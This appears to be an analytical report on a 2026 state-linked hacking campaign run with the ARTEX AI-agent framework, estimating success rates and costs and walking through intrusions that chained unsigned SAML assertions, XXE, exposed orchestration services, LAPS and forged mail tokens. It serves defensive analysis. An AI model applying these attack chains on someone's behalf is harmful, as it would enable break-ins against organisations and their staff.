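The server's reply is better evidence of a break-in than the agent's summary. If a command returned the machine's name, its user accounts and its internal network address, the agent almost certainly got in. But the machine may be a honeypot, a decoy that accepts weak passwords and returns plausible answers so that defenders can record what attackers do. If an attacker tries thousands of addresses, it would be unsurprising for a few of the successes to be honeypots.

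Agents can also break into a real system that doesn't belong to the targeted organization. A ministry's website may sit on a server that a hosting company runs for hundreds of customers, and a login page with the ministry's logo may belong to a contractor. Breaking into the hosting company's server is a successful intrusion, but whether it counts as an intrusion at the ministry depends on what else the attackers could reach from there.

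CrowdStrike's analysts know about these problems and presumably chose the label "moderate confidence" to allow for them. CrowdStrike gives no error rate for that label, so nobody outside the company can tell whether one in 20 of those cases is wrong or one in three. The nine confirmed cases should be much less affected, because an agent would have to make a serious error to record a working backdoor that isn't there, and CrowdStrike's analysts would recognize BLOODALCHEMY.

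### The attacks on Greek ministries

The best check on any of these counts would be for a victim or government to describe the same intrusion from its own records. Bot Mutiny noted that early accounts of the campaign cited no such confirmation, but one country has since produced what may be one.

On November 30, the Greek daily Kathimerini reported cyberattacks on the ministries of foreign affairs and justice. Focus FM's *Στόχοι κυβερνοεπιθέσεων τα υπουργεία Εξωτερικών και Δικαιοσύνης* (2026) relays that story and describes the attack on the foreign ministry as especially serious. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis held a meeting on cyber defenses the same day. That evening, Zachioti's *Κινεζικός δάκτυλος πίσω από τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις στα υπουργεία Εξωτερικών και Δικαιοσύνης* (2026) reported that the attackers had reached the unclassified email system but that the classified networks remained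 fully protected.

The next morning Michalis Bletsas, who heads Greece's National Cybersecurity Authority, told the broadcaster SKAI that the attacker "appeared to be a Chinese group known in our field". According to ProtoThema's *Greek Foreign Ministry cyberattack linked to known Chinese hacker group* (2026), he added "insofar as one can say" and did not name the group. He said the attacks had not happened in the past few hours but gave no date. Unnamed sources told ProtoThema that the attackers had used AI tools to get in, and government sources described a Europe-wide pattern of "machines that attack".

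Later that day, the authority announced that it had dealt with the attacks on both ministries (Katsaros, 2026, *Εθνική Αρχή Κυβερνοασφάλειας*). A day later, *China-Linked Hackers Breached Greece's Foreign Ministry, Cyber Chief Says* (Carassava, 2026) quoted the cybersecurity chief as saying that a group linked to the Chinese state had broken into the foreign ministry's network and accessed data on its diplomats and staff. An official has therefore confirmed a successful intrusion at the foreign ministry, and data theft is very likely. It is less clear what happened at the justice ministry, and much of the coverage says little more than that it was attacked.

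The name Vapor Panda came from the press, with several Greek outlets publishing it within a few hours on December 1. iefimerida's *Η κινεζική ομάδα Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο υπουργείο Εξωτερικών* (2026) describes the group as "reportedly" behind the attack, and Rethemnos News' *Η κινεζική ομάδα Vapor Panda πίσω από τις επιθέσεις στα υπουργεία* (2026) credits the name to information from Euronews. Sites that publish the same claim within hours of each other are usually repeating one or two original reports, so the number of sites adds little evidence for the claim.

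Ethnos' *Πώς έγινε η κυβερνοεπίθεση στο υπουργείο Εξωτερικών* (2026) is the most useful of these articles because its reasoning is visible. The newspaper retells CrowdStrike's account of the Greek government body, including the old authentication keys and the mailboxes, and presents it as an account of how attackers got into the foreign ministry's email. CrowdStrike had referred only to a Greek government entity, and the newspaper, or a source it doesn't name, identified that entity as the foreign ministry.

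The inference is plausible because both accounts involve a Greek public body, a Chinese group, AI tools and access to email. CrowdStrike's report also came out a month before the Greek story broke, which fits Bletsas's account that the attacks happened earlier.

Other details fit less well. CrowdStrike described one Greek body, but the Athens case involves two ministries. The unnamed European country whose foreign and justice bodies were both on the target list is probably not Greece, since CrowdStrike named Greece elsewhere in the same report and Cornelißen lists the Greek body and the unnamed country separately. Bletsas also told SKAI that hackers like these mainly want "to cause public concern", which does not fit a group that reads diplomats' mail and tries to stay hidden. That may have been a general remark about hackers, though, so I would not put much weight on it.

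Even a firm match might not be independent confirmation. According to Cretalive's *Η κινεζική ομάδα «Panda» πίσω από τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις στα υπουργεία* (2026), the Greek government learned of the attacks after a foreign country alerted a large cybersecurity company to a problem. If that company was CrowdStrike, as some Greek reports apparently have it, the Greek attribution may come from the same exposed controller as the original report. In that case, the government could still confirm from its own logs that somebody broke in, but it might be relying on CrowdStrike to identify the attacker, which is the claim the confirmation is supposed to test.

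On December 4, IANS's *Chinese hacking group suspected in cyberattacks on Greek ministries* (2026) described the suspicion of a Chinese group as based on preliminary findings. If the link holds up, the Greek case would give outside support to one entry in CrowdStrike's counts, a deep intrusion. We would learn almost nothing from it about the 130 or so other organizations in the 140, where the evidence is thinnest.

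## Work out the range of success rates

Nine out of 200 organizations is 4.5%. Vapor Panda targeted *more than* 200, so the share with confirmed post-exploitation is slightly lower (4.1% if there were 220 targets). The 70% figure that CrowdStrike gave Kapko is about 140 out of 200 and includes both confirmed and moderate-confidence intrusions.

The agents probably got into between nine and 140 organizations, depending mainly on how many of the unconfirmed cases are real.

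### Between nine and 140

Treating the nine confirmed intrusions as certain leaves 131 suspected ones. If q is the share of those 131 that really happened, the success rate is (9 + 131q) / 200.

| Share of the 131 that is real (q) | Organizations entered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | about 42 | 21% |
| 0.5 | about 75 | 37% |
| 0.75 | about 107 | 54% |
| 1 | 140 | 70% |

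The formula rests on four assumptions:

1. There were exactly 200 targets.
2. CrowdStrike's 70% refers to all of them.
3. The nine belong to the 140, and none of the other 131 is certain.
4. The agents got into none of the remaining 60.

The number of targets hardly matters. With 250 targets, 70% would be 175 organizations, and a q of 0.5 would still give 37%.

The denominator of the 70% matters much more. If CrowdStrike had recovered transcripts for only 100 of the targets and meant 70% of those, there would be 70 cases instead of 140. A q of 0.5 would then give a success rate of about 20%, and nothing would be known about the other 100 organizations.

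Counting only the nine as certain is probably too strict, because the 70% may include confirmed break-ins at other organizations. If 50 of the 140 were confirmed and half of the other 90 were real, the agents would have entered 95 organizations, or 47.5% of 200.

The success rate could be higher than 70% if the last assumption is wrong. For example, if the agents entered six of the remaining 60 organizations without leaving evidence that CrowdStrike could find, every rate in the table would rise by three percentage points, and the highest would be 73%.

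CrowdStrike has not put a number on q, and the label "moderate confidence" doesn't convert neatly into a probability. But a q below 0.5 would mean that the analysts were wrong more often than right about cases they considered well enough supported to report. That makes the upper part of the table, from 37% up, more likely than the lower part.

The lower part of the range remains possible because the analysts' errors may not be independent. If many of the 131 cases rest on the same kind of transcript entry, such as an agent's note that it had uploaded a web shell, one misunderstanding of such entries could invalidate dozens of cases. A q of 0.25 would be a bad result for CrowdStrike, but one or two repeated mistakes could produce it.

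### Why a confidence interval would mislead

Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 8.3% for nine out of 200 and about 63% to 76% for 140 out of 200. The two intervals are more than 50 points apart, and the three middle scenarios in the table fall between them, so neither interval reflects the full uncertainty.

Confidence intervals of this kind account for chance variation in a random sample. A pollster who interviews 200 voters uses one because another 200 would have given slightly different answers. The operator picked Vapor Panda's targets (foreign ministries, chipmakers and telecommunications companies) for their intelligence value, not at random, so the success rate against them is a poor guide to how the same agents would do against hospitals or town councils.

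The formula also requires the outcomes to be independent, and here they probably weren't. A password that works at one ministry may work at another that shares its login system. Agents that find a flaw in one company's file server can try it at every other target with the same software. Successes would then come in clusters, so 200 organizations would give less information about the success rate than 200 independent trials.

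Most of the uncertainty comes from doubt about whether a given transcript shows a real break-in and from missing observation, since the controller exposed its files only some of the time and CrowdStrike could not see into most of the targets' networks. These are larger problems than sampling error, and more data of the same kind would not fix them. If the campaign had hit 2,000 targets with 90 confirmed cases, the interval around 4.5% would shrink to between 3.7% and 5.5%, but q would be as uncertain as before.

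Varying the assumptions, as in the scenarios above, is cruder but more informative, because it shows how much each missing fact could change the answer.

### How the rate can change after publication

The 4.5% success rate includes in its denominator organizations added so late in the 11-day window that the operator had little time to reach post-exploitation. A rough correction is to leave them out. If the operator added targets at an even pace and reaching post-exploitation takes at least five days, only the 109 or so organizations added in the first six days could have become successes by the cutoff, and nine out of 109 is about 8%. If it takes at least eight days, only about 55 could have, and the rate is about 16%. Nobody has published the real delay, so these percentages are illustrations, but they show that 4.5% could be too low by a factor of two or more even if CrowdStrike missed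 no successes.

Finding an intrusion also takes time, because a victim has to notice something or get a warning, and then someone has to examine its systems. In November, some organizations seeking emergency help with a breach were turned away, according to an NBC News report cited in EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). Nothing links those organizations to Vapor Panda, but a shortage of investigators would delay confirmation for this campaign's victims as well.

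The number of the original 200 organizations that the agents have ever entered cannot fall, but the published rate could fall if investigators rule out some of the moderate-confidence cases or the operator adds targets faster than the agents succeed. If Vapor Panda had added 100 organizations on October 28, the share with confirmed post-exploitation would have dropped to 3% even with no improvement in defenses.

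### Reach and success rate

A campaign's yield depends on two things, its reach and its success rate:

expected successes = targets × success rate

A team that attacks 20 organizations and succeeds at 45% of them can expect nine victims, the same number as a team that attacks 200 and succeeds at 4.5%. The second team looks far less skilled if judged only by its success rate. At the high end of the range, a 70% success rate against 200 targets would produce 140 victims, while the first team could reach only 20 even if it never failed.

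CrowdStrike's main claim about ARTEX is that the attackers "can hit more targets in a faster period of time", as Meyers told Kapko. That can be true even if the agents are much worse than human hackers at breaking into a given organization. To show that ARTEX raised the success rate, CrowdStrike would need the rate for Vapor Panda's earlier campaigns against similar targets, counted in the same way, and the published accounts do not include it.

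A bank deciding how much to worry needs the success rate for organizations defended like itself, which may differ from the overall rate. If half of the 200 targets had a rate of 8% and the other half 1%, the overall rate would still be 4.5%. A government with several hundred agencies to protect cares more about the expected number of successes, which would grow as much from a tenfold increase in the number of targets as from a tenfold increase in the success rate.

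### What 1,500 commands an hour buys

Meyers compares up to 40 commands an hour by hand with more than 1,500 under ARTEX, which gives some idea of how the campaign could target more than 200 organizations. The time between commands falls from 90 seconds at 40 an hour to 2.4 seconds at 1,500.

Suppose a hacker works by hand for eight hours a day through the 11 days, entering 40 commands an hour. That makes 3,520 commands, or about 18 for each of 200 organizations. With 18 commands, a hacker can look around and occasionally get in where someone has left a system unsecured, but won't get far at a foreign ministry.

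Agents running day and night at 1,500 commands an hour would issue 396,000 in the same period, or nearly 2,000 per organization. A person would need 9,900 hours, about five years of full-time work, to type that many. The agents' total is probably an overestimate, because Meyers said that the tempo "could" exceed 1,500, which sounds more like a peak than an average. At a tenth of that tempo, the agents would still issue about 200 commands per organization, 11 times as many as a person would type in the same period.

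Commands are a poor measure of progress, however. An experienced hacker recognizes a server's software and tries the one thing that usually works, while an agent may try 30 things, including several that could not have worked. If ARTEX needs ten commands for every one that a skilled person would use, its advantage per hour shrinks from almost 38 times to less than four, though it would still have the advantage of working through the night.

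### The token bill for one intrusion

AI companies charge by the token, so the cost of one intrusion can be roughly estimated from the 1.4 billion input tokens that its planner agents consumed. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines the charge as the number of tokens times the price, so the only difficulty is finding the right price.

DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash, with new prices, on September 10, five weeks before the campaign. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the off-peak rates per million tokens as $0.15 for input, $0.003 for cached input, and $0.60 for output. Peak rates are double. An updated version came out on October 17, the day the campaign began. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists it at the same peak price of $0.30 per million input tokens, with a 98% discount for cached input.

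Caching greatly reduces the bill because an agent's requests mostly repeat earlier text. If a request begins with text that the company's servers have recently processed, the servers can reuse the stored result, and the customer pays a fiftieth of the normal price for that part.

For 1.4 billion input tokens, the cost works out as follows:

| Share of input cached | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
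| None | $210 | $420 |
| 50% | $107 | $214 |
| 90% | $25 | $50 |
| All | $4.20 | $8.40 |

The actual share of cached input is unknown, but it was probably high. DeepSeek (2026) said when it announced the model that charges for cached input often make up a large share of agents' costs. Cached tokens are priced at a fiftieth of the uncached rate, so they can account for half of an input bill only if they are 98% of the input. ARTEX's share may be lower than a typical agent's, because its planners work from a shared graph that keeps changing. If the software places the graph near the start of each request, the servers must process most of the text again after every update. Assuming a share of 90% allows for some of that, and puts the cost of the planners' input at $25 to $50.

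The time of day matters less. DeepSeek's peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. China time, Monday to Friday, so an operator who kept Chinese office hours would pay the peak rate for nearly everything. Agents running around the clock from October 17, a Saturday, would have spent less than a fifth of the 11 days in peak hours. At their average price, the bill without any caching would be about $250.

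It is also not certain which model the attackers used, because the published accounts identify it only as "DeepSeek". The older and more expensive V4-Pro cost $0.66 per million uncached input tokens off-peak in early September, which would make the bill $924, or about $31 with everything cached. But DeepSeek announced that from September 14 it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash at Flash rates, so a customer in October should not have paid more by asking for Pro.

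The operator could also have paid less. V4.1-Flash is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and other companies sell access to it. On October 18, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 11 providers, the cheapest at $0.05 per million uncached input tokens. At that price, all 1.4 billion tokens would cost $70 without caching.

Better-known American models would have cost much more. At the prices Franzen lists, and with 90% of the input cached, the same tokens would have cost about $1,060 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $1,330 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and $800 on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Those are small sums for an intelligence service, but they are 30 to 50 times DeepSeek's off-peak price, and the difference adds up over 200 targets.

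These sums leave out part of the AI bill. The 1.4 billion tokens cover only the planner agents' input. If the planners wrote one token for every 100 they took in, their output would add about $8 off-peak. The sums also leave out the worker agents, which run the tools and process the results, and may have used more tokens than the planners. Even if the workers used ten times as many, at the same prices and with the same caching, the intrusion's input would cost about $270 off-peak.

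### Why a low success rate can be good enough

The Hacker News quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the 1.4 billion tokens imply "far higher consumption" across the whole operation. If each of the 200 organizations took as many planner tokens as that one intrusion, the total would be about $5,000 at $25 per organization, or $42,000 without caching. Both totals are probably too high for the planners alone, because an agent that finds nothing to exploit can give up early, and CrowdStrike presumably picked this intrusion because it was large.

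If the total cost was $5,000, the lower estimate, the group paid about $550 for each of the nine organizations with confirmed post-exploitation, or about $35 for each of the 140 if all of those were real. On the $42,000 estimate, the figures are about $4,700 and $300, and even $4,700 would be a low price for a foothold in a foreign ministry.

More generally, an attempt is worth making if

success rate × value of a success > cost of an attempt

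If a success is worth $10,000, an arbitrary figure that is surely too low for a ministry, then an attempt that costs $25 pays off at any success rate above 0.25%, or one in 400. A person doing the same work by hand, at 40 commands an hour, would need 50 hours to run 2,000 commands. At $40 an hour that costs $2,000, so the attempt pays off only above 20%. An attacker with agents can therefore profit at success rates between 0.25% and 20%, where a manual campaign would lose money.

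When attempts take little effort, attackers also choose different targets. Suppose a team that can manage only 20 targets picks the 20 most promising and succeeds at 45% of them, for nine successes. If more attempts take almost no extra effort, the team may as well add 180 organizations where the chance of success is only 2%. That adds three or four successes on average, for an expected total of about 12.6, but lowers the overall success rate from 45% to 6.3%. The team is more dangerous despite its lower success rate, so a rate like 4.5%, even if it were the true rate of intrusion, would not show that ARTEX was failing.

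### Costs that tokens leave out

The main cost besides tokens is probably the time of the operator, whom Trent still considers essential. CrowdStrike describes a small team but doesn't give its size. One person working ten hours a day would have had 110 hours over the 11 days, or 33 minutes per organization. If each of the nine deepest intrusions took five hours of the operator's time, about 20 minutes would remain for each of the other organizations. At $40 an hour, the 110 hours would cost $4,400, close to the $5,000 estimate for tokens.

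The group could have doubled its token use in an afternoon, but adding operator hours at short notice is hard because a second operator has to know Windows networks, the malware and the kind of intelligence the customer wants. Above a certain number of targets, each additional one mostly adds to the queue of break-ins waiting for somebody to look at them.

The group also had some resources before the campaign started. Somebody had to develop or obtain the BLOODALCHEMY backdoor, and somebody had to steal or buy the old authentication keys that the operator gave the agents for the attack on the Greek government body. The controller, the other servers and the subscription to the second language model cost money, though extra requests under a subscription may cost nothing until the user reaches a limit. Once the agents have copied a ministry's mail, people who read the language have to work out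 what is worth knowing, perhaps with the help of another model.

The risk of getting caught is the hardest downside to quantify. Thousands of commands leave traces in thousands of logs, and a failed attempt can alert an organization that a quieter attacker would not have. Each additional target is another chance for somebody to notice. CrowdStrike has now published file and folder names that ARTEX leaves behind, and Trent notes that defenders can search for them on their own machines. Vapor Panda directed its agents from a single known controller, so one mistake in securing that server exposed its work against more than 200 organizations.

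## See what let the agents in and what stopped them

CrowdStrike obtained both target lists and transcripts of individual intrusions from the exposed controller. Press accounts of CrowdStrike's report describe three intrusions in some detail: at a pharmaceutical company, in a production container environment and at a Greek government entity. In each case the agents exploited existing weaknesses.

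### The pharmaceutical company

The intrusion began with a weakness in how the company handled logins. Many organizations let employees log in once and then use several applications. When an employee opens one of these, the login system sends the application a short document identifying the employee. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a common standard for these documents, calls them "assertions". The login system should sign each assertion cryptographically, and the application should check the signature. According to Zorz, the agent used an unsigned assertion, so the application evidently didn't require a signature. Without that requirement, anyone who knows the format can write an assertion and log in as someone else.

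A second flaw, called XML external entity (XXE), involved XML, a text format that SAML also uses. An XML document can refer to material stored elsewhere, known as an external entity, and a carelessly configured server will fetch whatever the document refers to. An attacker can use this to make the server fetch things the attacker can't reach directly.

Here the agent used it to reach the cloud instance metadata service. An instance is a virtual computer that a company rents in a cloud, and the metadata service gives each instance information about itself. That can include temporary credentials for the instance's role, which determines what it may do in the company's cloud account. Outsiders can't contact the service, but this request came from one of the company's own machines.

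The Hacker News reports that the role the agent obtained could issue administration commands to thousands of instances. From there the agent gained an enterprise administrator account, which usually gives control of nearly everything on a Windows network. Neither Zorz nor The Hacker News reports what the attackers did with the account, so it is unclear whether they stole data.

The agent seems to have done most of the technical work, including combining two flaws that might each have looked minor in an audit. It is less clear what the operator did. Somebody had to choose the company, and Trent describes one human instruction, about which computers to look for next, at a "global pharmaceutical organization". But that may be a different company, because Cornelißen counts two pharmaceutical victims among the three cases.

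### The production container environment

A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run and kept apart from other programs on the same machine. Companies with many containers use an orchestration service to start, stop and move them. "Production" means these were the live systems the business depended on, not test copies.

The orchestration service should have accepted orders only from logged-in administrators, but it required no login, so anyone who could connect to it could give it orders. The agents used it to get root access, which is full control of a Linux system. They also planted web shells. The Hacker News lists these first, which suggests that the agents used them to reach the orchestration service, but it doesn't state this in its summary.

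The agents then moved to the Windows side of the network, where they read passwords from Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS). LAPS gives each computer its own administrator password, so that one stolen password won't work on every computer, and stores the passwords centrally. Reading them requires permission, so the agents must have gained control of an account that had it, or of something equally powerful.

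Finally, the agents abused resource-based constrained delegation to impersonate a privileged account. This Windows feature lets a computer keep a list of accounts that can act on other users' behalf when they connect to it, so an attacker who can change the list can pose as a more powerful user. As with LAPS, the feature worked as Microsoft designed it, and the weakness was probably in who had permission to use it.

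Cornelißen places this intrusion at the second pharmaceutical company, while The Hacker News doesn't name the victim. The intrusion yielded at least root access to live systems and a privileged Windows identity. The operator may have contributed more here than at the first company. The operator's instructions about web shells and administrators' passwords would fit this sequence well, but Bot Mutiny doesn't link them to a particular victim.

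### The Greek government entity

In the Greek case, the agent got in using authentication keys that the operator supplied, according to CrowdStrike's account, which Zorz quotes. The keys were in a 2022 export of the mail server's directory. A mail server uses such keys to produce tokens, small pieces of data that it accepts as proof that somebody has already logged in. Anyone who has the keys can produce tokens too, so the agent forged one for an administrator and read people's mailboxes without a password.

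CrowdStrike says the organization had "likely" not changed the keys since the export. The forged token makes this nearly certain for at least one key, because a server should reject a token made with a key it no longer uses.

The agent then used VPN settings from a message in one user's sent mail. A VPN (virtual private network) lets a remote computer join an organization's internal network. The agent also needed a client key, a secret that identifies an authorized user or computer. The operator had one and told the agent it came from an email leak in May 2024. With both, the agent reached the internal network. iGuRu.gr's *VAPOR PANDA και ARTEX* (2026) warns against assuming that this entity was one of the two ministries in the later Greek reports.

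The agent's main contributions were forging the token, going through the mail and putting the VPN pieces together. An experienced hacker with the same keys could have done all of that, though more slowly.

It is unclear where the operator got a directory export from 2022. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, so it may have stolen the file itself in an earlier break-in, but it could also have bought the file or received it from another group. If Vapor Panda stole it, the October intrusion was partly a return to an old victim, and ARTEX explains less of its success. A group whose job is to collect access will have old keys and passwords for many organizations, and it has good reason to put those organizations on its target list. Some of the successes in CrowdStrike's 70% may therefore depend on credentials stolen over previous years.

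### What the agents added

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that only the speed and scale of these attacks were new. Trent agrees that the techniques were old and writes that the AI "simply found the old mistakes faster, in more places, in parallel". Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes several hacking groups using the tool to speed up work they already did, such as reconnaissance and attacks on web applications.

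The techniques were old, but trying many of them at once can change the result. Vapor Panda's agents worked on six kinds of route in parallel, from web applications to VPN connections. If each route independently offered a 10% chance of getting in, an attacker with time for all six would have a 47% chance of success, compared with 10% for an equally skilled attacker with time for only one. The real gain is probably smaller, since an organization that neglects its mail server often neglects its VPN too, and some of these routes open only once an attacker is inside.

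People also change course when something fails, but a human team has to decide whether another attempt is worth the time, while ARTEX just assigns the next task. Its agents can keep trying unpromising options long after a person would have moved on to another organization.

The FBI finds that ARTEX is especially good at exploiting systems that get less attention than an organization's main applications, including supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, sales-support tools and old services that nobody has switched off. A large company may have hundreds of these, set up by different departments over many years. Checking them all by hand is tedious, which has given them some protection. Agents remove that protection by automating the checks, which may explain why ARTEX does well against these systems.

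An ARTEX attack in September hit the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which warns other organizations about security flaws. The attacker got in through two flaws in Zammad, a program for handling support tickets. Cornelißen explains that one flaw let the attacker run code without logging in, and the other gave root access. Both were zero-days, meaning that attackers exploited them before a fix was available, so this attack didn't rely on old mistakes, and installing every update on time would not have helped.

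DIVD at first mentioned only an autonomous AI agent and later named ARTEX, according to press reports that Cornelißen and Bot Mutiny summarize. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent went from first access to root in 12 minutes. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) gives a much shorter time, perhaps because it counts from a later step. Bot Mutiny doesn't report whether the agent discovered the two flaws or somebody supplied them. If the agent discovered them, ARTEX can do considerably more than find old mistakes quickly; otherwise the case resembles the Greek one, except that it involved flaws instead of keys.

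### What the operator still had to supply

The operator decided which organizations to attack. Nothing in the three cases suggests that the agents could have identified a particular foreign ministry as a worthwhile target on their own, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to want to leave that choice to them.

The operator also supplied the stolen material in the Greek case. An agent can search public leaks, but a private collection built up over years is available only to its holder. Two groups running ARTEX with the same language model could therefore get quite different results against the same government.

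The operator also stepped in at turning points, perhaps because the agents were stuck, or perhaps because the operator knew what the group needed and could save time. If the agents were stuck, ARTEX would have failed more often without an expert, but if the operator was only saving time, a less skilled person might have succeeded too.

The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated campaigns. Vapor Panda's intrusions are weak evidence for that, because the person giving the instructions knew Windows networks and had custom malware and stolen keys. An intrusion of similar depth by someone without these advantages would be better evidence.

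### What stopped or slowed them

The FBI's alert has the clearest record of a defense working against ARTEX. It lists the agents' attempts to spread from machines the attackers already controlled to domain controllers, the servers that check logins on a Windows network. The agents tried several methods, some of which reuse stolen login data in place of a password. Endpoint protection blocked these attempts. This software runs on individual computers and servers, watches for signs of attack and can stop suspicious actions.

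The alert covers ARTEX generally, so these attempts may have nothing to do with Vapor Panda. The FBI doesn't specify how many organizations were involved, which product blocked the attempts or whether the agents later found another way. The attackers were also already inside by then, so an attack blocked at the domain controllers would still count as a successful intrusion, though a much less serious one than the pharmaceutical company's.

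The alert also isn't fully independent of CrowdStrike. It cites published reports, and its list of techniques includes unsigned SAML assertions, XXE flaws, LAPS passwords and a forged administrator token made with old keys. These almost certainly come from the three intrusions described above, so counting the FBI's list as further cases would count the same victims twice.

Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which suggests that the operator expected security software to interfere. However, CrowdStrike sells the sensor, so it benefits from publicizing this instruction.

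The agents' noisy traffic should also help defenders. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as heavy and likely to set off alerts, and Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, writes that attackers who use such frameworks give up stealth for speed. At DIVD the agent made more than 450,000 requests and ran 2,500 scripts, and Red Code reports that the institute found this activity easy to detect.

But detection only helps if somebody can act on it in time. The FBI warns that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A small ministry whose only security analyst reads overnight alerts at 9 a.m. might find a complete record of an attack that ended at 5 a.m. Noise is therefore most useful to organizations that have staff on duty at night or software that can disconnect a machine without human approval.

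CrowdStrike's own advice, which Cornelißen and Trent both summarize, corresponds closely to the three cases:

- Applications should reject SAML assertions without a valid signature.
- Companies should require IMDSv2, a newer version of Amazon's metadata service. It makes the caller obtain a token first, which an attacker usually can't do through a simple XXE flaw.
- Cloud roles that can send commands to other machines should cover as few machines as possible.
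- Organizations should replace long-lived keys, and Cornelißen specifically includes keys that survive in old backups and exports.

The advice also covers patching internet-facing servers and installing endpoint protection on internal ones. It is sensible, and most of it predates AI agents by years. But it is based on successful intrusions, and CrowdStrike hasn't shown how often organizations that followed it kept the agents out.

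Against an attacker who switches routes, measures that apply after the break-in should help more than closing a single way in. In the example with six possible ways in, closing one may take months and lowers the attacker's chance of getting in only from 47% to 41%. Later measures can do better because many routes lead to the same few places. An attacker who arrives by mail, by VPN or through a container will probably want the domain controllers eventually. Protecting those, and keeping any one role from controlling thousands of machines, limits the damage whichever way the attacker got in.

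### Why successes can't explain the failures

CrowdStrike reported evidence of a successful intrusion at about 70% of the targets. The other 30%, around 60 organizations, may have had better defenses or fewer forgotten servers. Or much of the difference may be due to the 11-day cutoff and the gaps in CrowdStrike's evidence. The public accounts of the campaign don't describe any failed attempt in enough detail to choose among these explanations.

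Microsoft wrote of Storm-0940's separate ARTEX campaign that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). That sentence doesn't explain why the agents often failed, or whether the organizations' defenses stopped them.

Without data on the organizations the agents failed to enter, a common weakness can be misleading. Suppose investigators examined all 200 organizations and found old keys or neglected servers at 126 of the 140 the agents had entered, or 90%. If 54 of the other 60 had the same problems, also 90%, the agents would have entered 70% of organizations with the weakness and 70% of those without it, so the weakness would not help explain which organizations were breached. If only 12 of the 60 had it, the agents would have entered 91% of organizations with the weakness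 and 23% of those without it, and fixing it would look urgent. The three published cases are compatible with either result.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical of the successes. A security company that wants to show what AI agents can do will pick intrusions with several interesting steps, and has less reason to describe yet another one where a sprayed password worked. Simple break-ins may well be much more common among the 140 than among the published cases, and the best defense against them might be an ordinary measure like a second login factor.

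The forged token would have failed if the Greek organization had changed its keys after 2022, and the agents could not have used the orchestration service as they did if it had required a login. Either organization might still have been compromised, because the agents would have tried something else, and in the Greek case the operator also had a VPN key.

CrowdStrike may already have the data to show what stopped the agents. The recovered transcripts should contain many failed attempts, including some at organizations the agents never entered. Defenders would learn more from a count of what blocked those attempts, even a rough one that named no organizations, than from another detailed account of a success.

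## Compare other campaigns run with AI agents

Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organizations, and post-exploitation was confirmed at nine. Such a gap is not unusual, and AI may not be the cause. Other investigators also found many more targets than confirmed victims, both in campaigns run with AI agents and in a Russian campaign from 2021, before hackers had such agents. Success rates are harder to compare because investigators counted organizations in some cases and cloud accounts, sign-ins or people in others.

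### Storm-0940's campaign with ARTEX

The closest parallel is a campaign by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft uses "Storm" as a provisional label for groups it doesn't yet know well enough to name permanently. Its *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on October 21, describes attacks on hundreds of organizations from September onward. Kapko (2026) reported in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the targets ranged from chemical companies and carmakers to law firms and media organizations.

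Most of the targeting failed, but the group gained "privileged cloud persistence at many organizations", according to the Microsoft passage that Greig quotes. This means the attackers obtained high-level permissions in those organizations' cloud systems and a way to keep them. That is post-exploitation, so Microsoft's "many" is more comparable to Vapor Panda's nine than to the 140 in CyberScoop's headline, although "many" out of "hundreds" could mean 20 or 100.

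It's also unclear whether Microsoft meant that Storm-0940 failed against most organizations or in most individual attempts. If it meant organizations, Storm-0940 got into fewer than half of its targets, well below the 70% that CrowdStrike gave for Vapor Panda with the same tool in overlapping weeks. If it meant attempts, the statement is compatible with almost any success rate against organizations. For example, an attacker who gets into a company by trying 1,000 passwords and finding one that works has failed in 99.9% of attempts.

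Microsoft was well placed to see failures because it runs the login system for Microsoft 365, its email, document and other cloud services. Its records should cover nearly every attempt to sign in to its cloud, but much less of what the same agents did to other companies' products.

The attackers sometimes gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. Greig reports this for "multiple instances", while Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*, writes "often", which makes it sound typical. These are probably the fastest cases, and without a median we can't tell how long an ordinary intrusion took. The FBI's similar warning probably comes from Microsoft's report, since the alert cites the same reference for both the warning and the ConnectWise attack.

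### Four days of failed passwords

From October 11 to 14, just before the ConnectWise attack, Storm-0940 sprayed passwords at 327 accounts in eight organizations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. Kapko describes the effort as unsuccessful.

The 151,000 failures average about 26 a minute over four full days, much lower than the peak. The group made more than 111,000 of these failed attempts on the first day, which suggests a large burst followed by lighter activity.

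Most of the attempts could not have worked even with the right password, because login systems temporarily lock an account after several wrong guesses. According to Microsoft's figures in Greig's article, nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, which leaves roughly 3,000 attempts that tested a password, or about nine per account. The attackers sent more than 1,000 attempts to each of 48 accounts, and nearly all of those attempts must have been wasted. A slower attack would have tested more passwords with less traffic.

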